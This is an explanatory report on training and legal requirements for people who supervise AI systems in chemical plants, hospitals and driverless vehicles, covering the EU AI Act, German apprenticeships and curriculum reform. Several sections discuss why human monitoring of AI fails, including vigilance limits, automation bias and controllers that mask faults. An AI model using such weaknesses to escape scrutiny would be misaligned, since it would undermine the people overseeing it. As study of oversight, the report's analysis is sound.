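# Training pipelines for people who supervise AI in high-stakes workplaces

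## What AI supervisors do and how dual vocational training works

An AI supervisor monitors an AI system in operation and can correct, override or stop it. Control-room operators, pilots, radiologists and machinists all do some of this work, usually in jobs that existed before the AI system arrived. A training pipeline is the whole route by which people become and stay competent at such a job, from entry through curriculum, practice, examination and licence to refresher training. Industrial countries have built similar pipelines for earlier machines. Germany and Switzerland trained whole occupations to work with computer-controlled machine tools and automatic chemical plants, mostly through apprenticeships, and left a good written record of what they taught and when.

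### One job in a control room

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, makes synthetic rubber. At its plant in Yokkaichi, a distillation column separates butadiene, one of the raw materials, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level or product quality drops, and the plant saves money by heating the column with waste heat instead of fresh steam. Changes in the weather disrupt both the liquid level and the waste heating. Two valves control the balance between them, but the plant's conventional control software could never operate the valves properly, so operators set them by hand and readjusted them whenever something disturbed the column.

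In 2020 the company began a trial with Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems. Yokogawa's AI controller learned on a simulation of the plant by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward for good results). Operators then typed in the settings it proposed. On 17 January 2022 the controller began to move the valves directly, and it did so for 35 days without a break. It resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and by March 2023 it had run the column for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the column used 40 percent less steam than under manual control. Operators stopped making manual inputs.

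The operators still monitor the column, whose level the controller should hold within 5 percent of a target. They have to notice when something is wrong, which is hard because the controller sometimes moves the valves in ways that, according to the staff, no human would think of, so an odd movement may still be a good one. They have to diagnose the fault, and a bad sensor, a change in the feed and a mistake by the controller can look much alike on a screen. They have to intervene, if necessary by stopping the controller. Once the column is steady, someone has to judge whether the controller is fit to operate the valves again.

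In interviews for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff said that operators phoned a colleague on the project several times during the 35 days to ask whether they might stop the AI. The nervousness later passed, and the staff put the controller's reliability at 100 percent. They said they had never worried much because they could always stop the AI and return to normal control. But normal control had never managed those two valves, so returning to it presumably means that an operator works them by hand again, which nobody on the team now does from day to day.

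*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes supervision as a loop of much the same steps and explains what each one depends on. Monitoring works only if the relevant information reaches the supervisor, who must then detect it and read it correctly. Intervention requires authority, skill, willingness, a grasp of the situation and an action that is still possible in the time left. The Yokkaichi phone calls were about authority, because the operators had seen something that bothered them and did not know whether they were allowed to act on it. Training can improve detection, interpretation and skill, but it can do little about a display that hides the important reading or a manager who resents every stoppage, so a well-trained supervisor can still fail.

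AI takes over more of the work at some plants than at others. At Marl in Germany, and at Antwerp, Evonik uses AI models trained on more than a million simulated operating states to recommend settings within seconds, and the operator decides whether to adopt them. At the Kawasaki refinery, according to ENEOS (2024), an AI system has run a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024, monitoring 930 sensors and adjusting 13 valves at the same time. A supervisor at Marl can check each recommendation against their own judgement, but a supervisor at Kawasaki has to judge the system's overall behaviour because nobody could check 13 simultaneous valve movements one by one.

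### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this predicament in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be unusual and difficult, and lose the routine work that kept them in practice. When the automatic system fails, the process is probably already going wrong, so the person who takes over needs more skill than average but is likely to have less.

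Part of that skill is manual. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and undershoots the target. Finer skills, such as timing and judging the size of each correction, fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for some years may control it like a novice. Worse, they may be unable to tell whether a fluctuating reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own poor corrections.

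Operators' knowledge of the process also fades if they don't use it often. They build a working understanding of a plant by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace this, since trainees would neither understand nor remember much of what they were taught. She also saw that the loss would show up late, because the first people to watch an automated plant used to run it by hand and still have skills that their successors will lack.

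Supervisors also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

Monitoring is also difficult. Vigilance experiments had shown by 1950 that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, and somebody has to notice when they fail. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more variables than a person can consider, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge thought the person could judge only whether the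 decisions seemed acceptable in general, and that even this might be impossible.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. They should learn general strategies more than set responses, because they can't rehearse unforeseen faults.

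Three terms for how supervisors fail recur in the research. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice (a commission error) or missing a problem because the machine did not report it (an omission error). The definition comes from Mosier and colleagues and is quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it occurs when operators have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of use.

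Automation bias can be large. In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. Twelve of the last 40 ratings were wrong. On those images, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to about 20 percent, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. The researchers invented the product and chose its error rate, so these figures are not estimates of what happens in a working hospital. Still, the experienced readers resisted the bad advice much better than the inexperienced ones, which suggests that skill in the underlying work gives a supervisor some protection.

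Whether Bainbridge's argument applies to AI is open to dispute. Her paper is short, draws its evidence from other people's studies, and concerns computers that followed fully specified rules. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think the argument applies with more force to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little direction. They argue that users get so many requests for approval that they stop reading them, and over time lose the habits of critical thought needed to judge them. Theirs is a position paper, and they describe the evidence specific to agents as still emerging.

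The opposing view is that AI can also handle the rare, hard cases. Honeywell, another maker of control systems, sells something close to this. In June 2026, after a live demonstration at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, it introduced a platform whose AI agents detect abnormal situations and act on the operator's behalf (Honeywell, 2026). In pilots, the platform gave warning an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm incident. Honeywell markets it as a way for less experienced operators to run a plant as if they had a veteran's knowledge, now that veterans are retiring.

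If that holds up, people will face fewer emergencies, but those that reach them will be the ones the agents couldn't resolve, and the person on shift will by design be less experienced than her predecessor. Older automatic fault handling also leaves human operators to diagnose novel or compound upsets, because it relies on faults that engineers specified in advance, according to *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026). Operators may have to do this during an alarm flood, when many alarms go off in quick succession (*From Detection to Action*, 2026).

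How much training supervisors need depends largely on what happens if nobody takes over. Bainbridge accepted that a plant should shut itself down where that is simple and cheap, and that failures developing within seconds need an automatic response whatever it costs. Her argument applies to jobs where someone has to keep the process going while working out what is wrong, as with an aircraft in the air. Supervisors need the deepest training in those jobs.

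### How an apprenticeship works

Bainbridge's remedy was practice, which makes up most of the German dual system, a form of vocational training that combines work in a firm with part-time schooling under a national curriculum. A young person who wants to become a chemical plant operator applies to a company and signs a training contract with it, and the company pays her while she learns. She spends three or four days a week at work and one or two at a vocational school. In *Expertise at Work*, Salomons, vom Baur and Zierahn-Weilage (2025) report that apprenticeships usually last three years, though a minority last two or three and a half.

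Under the Vocational Training Act of 1969, almost every occupation in the dual system has a training regulation, a legally binding national curriculum, so the company does not choose what an apprentice learns. The regulation sets the occupation's title, the length of training, the skills and knowledge to be taught, the order of teaching, and the examination requirements. An outside board, rather than the company, gives the written and practical exams. Its members come in equal parts from employers' associations, employees' associations and the teaching staff of vocational schools. Employers therefore know fairly well what a certificate from another part of Germany is worth.

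Between 1975 and 2021, vocationally trained people made up on average 70 percent of the German workforce, against 12 percent with a university degree. About 70 percent of trainees are in the dual system under the 1969 Act. Trainees in health, education and social services mostly attend vocational schools outside it. That limits the lessons the dual system offers for AI supervision, because much of the high-stakes work that AI is entering is in hospitals.

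Dual vocational training is a very good test case for factories and process plants because its curricula are dated. Each new training regulation appears in the Federal Law Gazette, and firms have to follow it. Anyone who knows a worker's occupation and year of training can look up what that worker had to learn about computer-controlled lathes, for example, and how many years the occupation kept preparing people for machines that factories were already replacing. In most countries, schools decide training content locally or do not write it down.

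Salomons and colleagues collected 756 curricula for 492 occupations, going back to 1971. They compared cohorts from before and after a curriculum change with the same cohorts in occupations whose curriculum had not changed. Entrants trained under the new curriculum earned 3.3 percent more on average. Wages are a poor measure of whether someone can catch a machine's mistake, and regulations record what firms had to teach, which is not always what they taught. But the regulations' dates are reliable, and few other training records show so clearly when an occupation's training caught up with its technology.

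Dual vocational training has a weakness when AI takes over a task, because apprentices get their practice at the firm, and a firm can offer practice only in work its people still do. An apprentice who joined the butadiene team at Yokkaichi today would find nobody setting the two valves by hand. The people who could teach her are also leaving. A division director at ENEOS Materials listed the retirement of experienced staff among the industry's severe difficulties when he welcomed the AI controller.

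A pipeline for AI supervisors has to contain more than a traditional apprenticeship. It begins with a statement of the competence required. In the European Union, part of this comes from the AI Act, which, according to *Beyond Automation*, a paper on AI in medicine, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That competence has to be turned into a curriculum, which somebody has to revise as the AI systems change. Supervisors then need practice with failures, because watching a system that works doesn't prepare them for the hard part of the job. A licence certifies that they can do the job, and repeat tests check that they still can years later. All of these steps assume that supervisors have hands-on skill in the work the AI system now does, so once ordinary production no longer teaches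 that skill, the pipeline has to teach it another way.

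## What the law requires of AI supervisors and their employers

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the broadest law on the supervision of AI at work, and it splits responsibility between providers and deployers. The provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and it must build the system so that people can supervise it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital or an electricity company, and it must assign suitable people to supervise it. Both duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, which include AI that sorts job applicants, AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity or water, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices.

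Neither duty applies yet, because the EU postponed both in July 2026. The law that postponed them also softened a more general duty to train staff, which does apply.

### What a supervisor must be able to do

Article 14 comes closest to a job description. In the consolidated text published by a law firm, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it requires providers to supply a high-risk system in such a way that its supervisors can:

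- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

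This is close to the loop of monitoring and intervention that Gaube and colleagues describe, but Article 14 regulates the product rather than the person supervising it. For example, the provider of a system that flags suspected brain haemorrhages on CT scans can meet Article 14 by displaying a probability score, explaining the score in the manual, and giving the radiologist a way to dismiss a flag. The hospital is responsible for whether the radiologist understands the score. The provider also has some latitude, since it must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

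The clause on automation bias differs from the others because no interface can guarantee a state of mind. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but someone who knows that people trust machines too much may still miss the machine's next error. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubted that a duty to make people aware of the bias is enough, and wanted technical standards to draw on research into its causes.

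The Act requires two supervisors for one kind of system, AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. Governments can waive this in policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. A second check may not double the safety, because the second person may be less careful knowing that there is a first. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system with two designated supervisors, they found a risk that neither would take full responsibility.

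Article 13 may be more useful to trainers than Article 14. It requires providers to supply instructions that state the accuracy they measured in testing, the foreseeable circumstances that reduce it, any known circumstances in which using the system may endanger health or safety, and the oversight measures they intend. Anyone writing a course for supervisors could start from that list and have them practise on the faults it describes.

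### What the employer owes

Article 26(2) requires deployers to ensure that their AI supervisors have the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support, but the Act defines none of these. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The standard of competence therefore depends on the provider's manual and how the employer interprets it.

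Article 26's authority requirement addresses the uncertainty behind the phone calls at Yokkaichi, because an employer would have to decide beforehand whether operators may stop the AI. "Support" can probably be interpreted to cover time, staffing and someone to call.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires supervisors to have the "necessary" competence, but it sets no syllabus, minimum hours, examination, certificate or repeat test. German training regulations are far more specific, and the licensing rules for pilots and reactor operators go further still. One employer could rely on a half-day course from the vendor and another on a three-year apprenticeship, and an inspector would have no minimum to measure either against. Fines for breaching Article 26 run up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which gives employers a reason to take it seriously. But an inspector would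 have to argue case by case that a person lacked the necessary competence, most likely after something had gone wrong.

This vagueness is defensible, because the same article governs software that ranks job applicants and software that reads medical scans, and one syllabus would not suit both. European product law usually puts general requirements in the statute and the detail in technical standards. Article 2(11) also lets member states pass laws that protect workers' rights more strongly than the Act does where employers use AI, and encourage or allow collective agreements that do so. Unions and employers' associations could perhaps use this provision to negotiate training hours, or a guarantee that nobody faces discipline for stopping a system in good faith, which Article 26 does not include.

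### AI literacy before and after July 2026

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers all staff who work with AI systems, high-risk or not, and has applied since February 2025. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The original version required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff.

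Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording. Employers must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. Under a new sentence, they do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual (Council of the EU, 2026). Employers must still take account of people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and of the context in which those people will use the system.

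The legislators changed the duty because companies had told them that a strict requirement to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every kind of organisation, and because data pointed to an extra burden on smaller firms, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission had wanted to drop the employers' duty altogether, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as a compromise between the Council, which wanted a purely voluntary model, and Parliament, which wanted a more prescriptive one. The firm calls the new duty a binding "obligation of means", which requires employers to make an effort but not to succeed.

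The old wording required employers only to make their best efforts, not to achieve a particular result, but it did contain a benchmark. A court could have asked whether the level of literacy was sufficient for the work, and the new text gives it no basis for that question. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member states' representatives, must adopt recommendations with common objectives that take account of European competence frameworks. The preamble gives two examples of these frameworks, one for citizens' digital skills and one for primary and secondary schools. Neither was written for someone who has to decide whether to override a controller.

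The softer Article 4 matters for AI supervisors mainly because of timing. The Omnibus did not change the requirement in Article 26(2) that they have the necessary competence, but until that requirement takes effect, Article 4 is the only training duty in the AI Act that covers them.

### Which systems, and from when

Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The legislators moved that date because technical standards were late and several member states had not yet set up the authorities that will enforce the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text with the new dates.

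| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in the softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight duties (Articles 14 and 26) for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent design requirements for AI in machinery, under the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |
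| High-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to the preamble, the exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. The exemption covers "operators", which under the Act include deployers. A private hospital that installs an unchanged 2027 model in 2030 would therefore seem to have no duties to its supervisors under Article 26. Many AI products will eventually lose the exemption because they change often, but industrial equipment can stay in service for decades.

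The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main scheme and into a part where almost none of the Act's provisions apply. It also instructed the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The provisions to be carried over include all the design requirements, among them Article 14, but not Article 26. Manufacturers of AI-controlled machine tools will therefore have to make them supervisable, but the new requirements won't include an equivalent of the duty to assign competent, trained and authorised people. Read literally, the new arrangement also means that Article 4 no longer applies to those machines. Employers still have general duties under workplace safety law to train people on the equipment they use, though those duties predate AI and don't mention it.

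The law is harder to apply to process plants. Under the Omnibus, AI systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Performance optimisation seems a fair description of both the controller at Yokkaichi and Evonik's models at Marl. Annex III's entry on critical infrastructure covers digital networks, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production. A controller like Yokkaichi's in Europe would therefore probably fall outside Articles 14 and 26, except perhaps as part of a regulated product. The EU's rules on major chemical accidents would still require the plant to train its operators, but without reference to AI.

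### Guidance and standards so far

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk AI in May 2026, more than three months late. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the drafts cover only how to decide whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on complying with the duties would follow. The law firm Arthur Cox explained that, under the drafts, employers can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human to the process, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

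*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* listed guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers among the Commission's plans for 2026. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidance on Article 26. It sets no deadline for that guidance, although the preamble urges the Commission to have its support measures ready in time. This guidance is the most likely place for an official view on what "necessary training" means.

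A European standard on human oversight is also in preparation. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was published on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. It contains terminology, requirements and guidance for every sector, and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. This focus suits a standard meant to support Article 14, but the standard is unlikely to provide a syllabus for supervisors in control rooms or hospital wards. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), closed for comments in February 2026 and, judging by its title, offers guidance rather than requirements.

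European standards bodies can specify what a person must be able to do. CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), another draft, describes the role and its tasks, lists the competences it requires and covers how to demonstrate them. A similar standard for the people who have to stop an AI system, rather than advise on it, would give Article 26 much of the content it lacks.

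### Germany's technical supervisors

Driverless vehicles are also outside Articles 14 and 26, because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval. German road law fills the gap by defining the supervisor's job and setting entry requirements for it.

In July 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. Every such vehicle needs a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a natural person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres. If a delivery van blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car may not break the traffic rule on its own. It stops in the safest place available with its hazard lights on, which the act calls a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the data are good enough and the manoeuvre looks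 safe, the supervisor approves it and the car carries it out. The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle when the system signals the need, react to warnings about its technical state, and contact the passengers when it has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

An ordinance of June 2022 requires supervisors to have a technical qualification at the level of an engineering degree or a state-certified technician, in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering. They also need a driving licence for the class of vehicle they supervise, and training by the manufacturer, which the 2021 act obliges manufacturers to offer. State-certified technicians normally train for about two more years after an apprenticeship and some time at work, so the requirement is well above an ordinary apprenticeship.

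An engineering degree is a rough proxy for the ability to supervise. Nobody has shown that engineers are better than experienced bus drivers at judging whether a vehicle should cross a solid line to pass, and public transport companies that want to staff control rooms with their own dispatchers have a fair complaint. The manufacturer also trains people on its own product, and no outside examiners test them as they do German apprentices. Still, a regulator can check a degree and a licence in a few minutes, whereas nobody can check "necessary competence" that quickly.

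The larger difference from the AI Act is that the legislators reduced the human's task before specifying who could do it. Technical supervisors don't have to watch the road continuously, so the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described mostly goes away. They don't take over at speed, because the car must already have brought itself to a safe stop. If in doubt, they can leave it there, though this may cause a traffic jam. This arrangement works because a car, unlike an aircraft, can stop almost anywhere within seconds. The owner must also take out liability insurance that covers the supervisor.

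Since December 2025, a separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving, in which someone steers a vehicle from a control station. That person is a driver, with a driver's duties, and has a much more demanding job from moment to moment.

### Vehicles per person

In the United States, companies have largely decided for themselves how to staff remote support for driverless cars. In February 2026 Waymo, which runs the largest American service, answered questions from Senator Edward Markey about its remote workers. It said that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, and that some of the assistants worked in the Philippines. By Waymo's account, the assistants hold driving licences and respond to the car's requests for information, such as whether a lane is closed, but don't steer it. The software can reject their suggestions. They therefore have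 much less authority than a German technical supervisor, who can deactivate the vehicle at any moment.

There are about 43 cars per person, or somewhat fewer, since part of the fleet is always parked. Whether that is too many depends on how often the cars need help. If each car needs help for a share *p* of its running time, a person serving *N* cars is busy for an average of *N × p* of the shift. Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi business, said in November 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that the cars received assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. Its assistants were therefore busy for between 30 and 80 percent of a shift. At 43 cars per person, the average stays below 100 percent only if each car needs help less than 2.3 percent of the time. That is plausible for newer software, but the margin matters because waiting times grow steeply long before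 staff are fully occupied.

Averages are also reliable only if cars get into difficulty independently of one another. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of such junctions, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, cars stood waiting at intersections, and Waymo suspended the service. One supervisor for every 43 cars can be ample on an ordinary Saturday but far too few during an outage like this, and more training for individual assistants would not have helped. Whoever sets the ratio has to plan for the worst event that could affect many cars at once, much as control rooms plan for alarm floods.

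Regulators have begun to set requirements for remote supervision of driverless vehicles, mostly about communication. A California statute whose main provisions took effect in July 2026 requires these vehicles to carry a two-way voice link so that emergency crews can talk to a remote human operator. It also lets police issue the company a notice when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic rule. Neither California's statute nor Germany's 2021 act limits how many vehicles one person may supervise, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on workload either. The only phrase in Article 26 that an overloaded supervisor could appeal to is "necessary support".

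### Whether people can do the job at all

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that they share two defects. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and add their own biases. Second, because the policies assume that oversight works, they legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, and that human takes the blame when something goes wrong.

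If Green is right, a training pipeline could make matters worse, because putting certified people in a job no one can do would make the arrangement look sounder than it is.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify doing so and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public and its representatives should then be able to review and reject the plan. Green wants the decision about whether to use a system to come before any decision about who will watch it.

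Defenders of oversight mostly accept the evidence against it but dispute the conclusion. Gaube and colleagues cite Green's paper and concede that the mere presence of supervisors can create an illusion of control, that supervisors can become scapegoats, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of many interacting agents. But they attribute failure to missing conditions, such as supervisors being able to intervene without too much effort, expense or damage to their reputation. On this view, an employer who rewards staff for accepting AI outputs quickly has designed a bad job, and the failures that follow are weak evidence of what people can do in a good one.

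In research on work design, Gudela Grote, Sharon Parker and Kevin Crowston have argued that control over an AI system and accountability for it should stay aligned across its developers and users, so that nobody answers for what they cannot influence. McClune (2026) makes a similar point in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, writing that the human in the loop needs a real job.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish kinds of success that legislators tend to confuse. In a handover, the supervisor takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the supervisor spots a wrong output and decides whether to override it. Synergy, the most demanding aim, requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. Much of Green's evidence concerns the last two, in settings such as courts and welfare offices, where an official sees a risk score and may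 not learn for years, if ever, whether it was wrong. Operators at a distillation column see the effects of their interventions within minutes or hours, which is a reason to expect them to do better and to test findings about judges in control rooms before applying them there.

Gaube and colleagues turned their conditions into a template for documenting who monitors what and who may intervene, and they tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. This was useful for exposing unclear roles, but they didn't measure whether any supervisor caught more errors, and they list the evaluation of oversight among the open problems. An employer can also claim to meet the conditions of competence, training, authority and support while still having somebody watch 43 screens.

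The two sides differ mainly on what should happen when the conditions aren't met, or when nobody knows whether they are. In Green's view, the agency may not use the system in either case. Gaube and colleagues leave open which response is warranted where meaningful oversight turns out to be impossible. The AI Act does not adopt Green's position in either case. Article 15 requires a provider to declare how accurate its system is and to disclose the metrics used. No provision requires the deployer to show, before the system goes live, how often the people assigned to supervise it notice when it is wrong.

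## How a vocational curriculum is changed and how long it takes

A German training regulation can list the faults apprentices must learn to find and the tasks they must perform in front of examiners. Article 26 of the AI Act contains no such list for people who supervise AI. But many people have to agree on a training regulation before it becomes law, and the first apprentices trained under it then need at least three more years to qualify.

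### From request to regulation

The request for a change usually comes from a trade association, an employers' umbrella organisation or a trade union. It can also come from the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB), which researches vocational training and organises the drafting of regulations. No rule requires anyone to review a regulation after a set number of years. According to *Mehr Effizienz und Agilität bei der Ordnung von Berufen* (2025), a position paper by the Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA), whether a regulation needs to change depends on working practice. Its age isn't a sufficient reason, and a new technology such as AI is never the only reason. The interests of a single company aren't sufficient either, because firms of every size and region have to be able to carry out the regulation. In effect, the process starts only once a technology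 has spread fairly widely.

The social partners (employers' associations and trade unions) then have to agree on what BIBB calls benchmarks, an outline of the future regulation that runs from the occupation's title to a catalogue of skills. BDA says this usually takes a few months but sometimes several years. The butchers' association, Deutscher Fleischer-Verband, reported in *Fachkräftegewinnung und Ausbildung* (2026) that the reform for the trade's sales staff had been running for almost eight years. The food workers' union would not accept an optional two-year apprenticeship, a dispute unrelated to technology. The employers would like to limit this phase to two years, or three if BIBB carries out a preliminary study.

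Once they agree, the employers' coordinating body (KWB) and the trade union confederation (DGB) apply jointly to the responsible ministry, normally the economics ministry. For example, *Mikrotechnologe/Mikrotechnologin Antrag auf Neuordnung der Ausbildung* (2026) is their one-page application of 20 July about microtechnologists, who work in semiconductor and microsystems production. KWB and DGB argue that the existing regulation does not adequately cover the technologies in use, citing digitalisation and automation. They also mention a shortage of skilled workers, which a more attractive occupation might ease.

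The ministry discusses the application with everyone involved and then instructs BIBB to start work. The two sides send equal numbers of experts from companies, usually three per occupation. These experts normally meet four to six times to draft the regulation, while a committee from the federal states writes a matching curriculum for the vocational schools. BIBB's *Training regulations and how they are developed* (2025) puts the agreed limits at about one year for the whole procedure and eight months for the experts. All parties must agree to the result. The justice ministry then checks its legal form, and the responsible ministry publishes it in the Federal Law Gazette.

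Salomons and colleagues allow another six months for enactment, so a new regulation takes about 18 months from the official start. *From the modernisation of professions to new job profiles*, by the employers' group BDA, estimates around two years if there are no major differences.

BIBB uses the dental assistant as its model case. The regulation for that occupation dated from 2001. From spring 2019 to summer 2020, BIBB studied whether it needed changing, and the parties fixed the benchmarks in November 2020. The experts met from March to September 2021, and the new regulation appeared in March 2022, in time for the training year that began in August. Apprentices who started then and took the full three years finished in the summer of 2025, six years after the study began. The last intake under the old rules started in 2021 with a 20-year-old curriculum.

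About 7 percent of curriculum updates give firms a grace period before they must switch. It lasts 15 months on average, though metalworking firms got more than two years after the 1987 reform.

In Switzerland, a commission for each occupation has to review its training ordinance about every five years, while in Germany a review depends on whether an association thinks a change is worth the negotiation. A Swiss review can conclude that nothing needs changing, and many Swiss technical apprenticeships last four years, so the graduates don't necessarily arrive sooner. Leading firms supply much of the content through their professional association, which gives Swiss firms that adopt a technique early a direct way to get it into the curriculum for the whole occupation. Swiss research has found that firms that train apprentices tend to be more innovative.

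### Fifty years of updates

Estimates of how long German training regulations last depend on the counting method. In the BIBB project report *Identifikation von ordnungsrelevanten Indikatoren für den Aufbau einer systematischen, berufsbezogenen Dauerbeobachtung*, Schad-Dankwart, Blankart and colleagues (2023) found that the most recently replaced regulations had been in force for an average of 23 years, with a median of 19.5. Salomons and colleagues arrive at an average of 15.3 years, but they include only curricula updated between 1971 and 2021. This excludes occupations such as brass instrument making, whose curriculum did not change in that period. They also estimate that a curriculum has a 3.8 percent chance of changing in any one year, which would correspond to one change every 26 years.

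The BIBB researchers considered using a regulation's age as a warning sign but rejected the idea because ages varied too widely. Two regulations from 1937, for precious metal assayers and fine polishers, were still in force when the researchers wrote.

To find out whether technology drives the updates, Salomons and colleagues compared the text of their 756 curricula with that of American patents from 20 to 25 years earlier. They used only breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Software turned each document into a list of numbers based on its vocabulary, so that documents on similar subjects got similar lists. The researchers then counted how many digital patents each curriculum closely matched. The matches look sensible; for example, the patent closest to the travel agents' curriculum was for a computer system that plans trips.

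Curricula with more matches, and so more exposure to technology, changed more often. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised the yearly chance of an update by 1.24 percentage points, from 3.8 to about 5 percent. Fifteen years after the researchers first observed them, about 60 percent of the more exposed curricula had changed, compared with 30 percent of the less exposed ones.

Patents made almost no difference to curricula for the first 15 years, and the link became statistically clear only after about 20. A patent can precede a working product by years, and most firms buy the product later still, so this doesn't show that German curricula trail the shop floor by 20 years. The study can't determine how much of the delay was due to slow committees rather than the slow spread of machines.

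The average curriculum update drops almost 200 distinct words and adds about 170, out of a vocabulary of perhaps 450. Between 1976 and 2021, the routine content of apprentices' training fell sharply. Two-thirds of that fall came from changes to curricula and the rest from apprentices choosing different occupations.

It is harder to establish whether the updates help workers, because wages change for many reasons. Salomons and colleagues estimated their 3.3 percent gain for new entrants with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in pay in occupations whose curriculum was updated with the change in occupations whose curriculum stayed the same. To use invented figures, suppose that people trained under an old curriculum start at 70 euros a day, and people trained under its replacement a few years later start at 75. If newcomers' pay in an occupation with an unchanged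 curriculum rose from 70 to 72.70 euros over the same years, the researchers would attribute the remaining 2.30 euros, or 3.3 percent, to the update. The method assumes that pay in the two occupations would have moved in parallel without the update.

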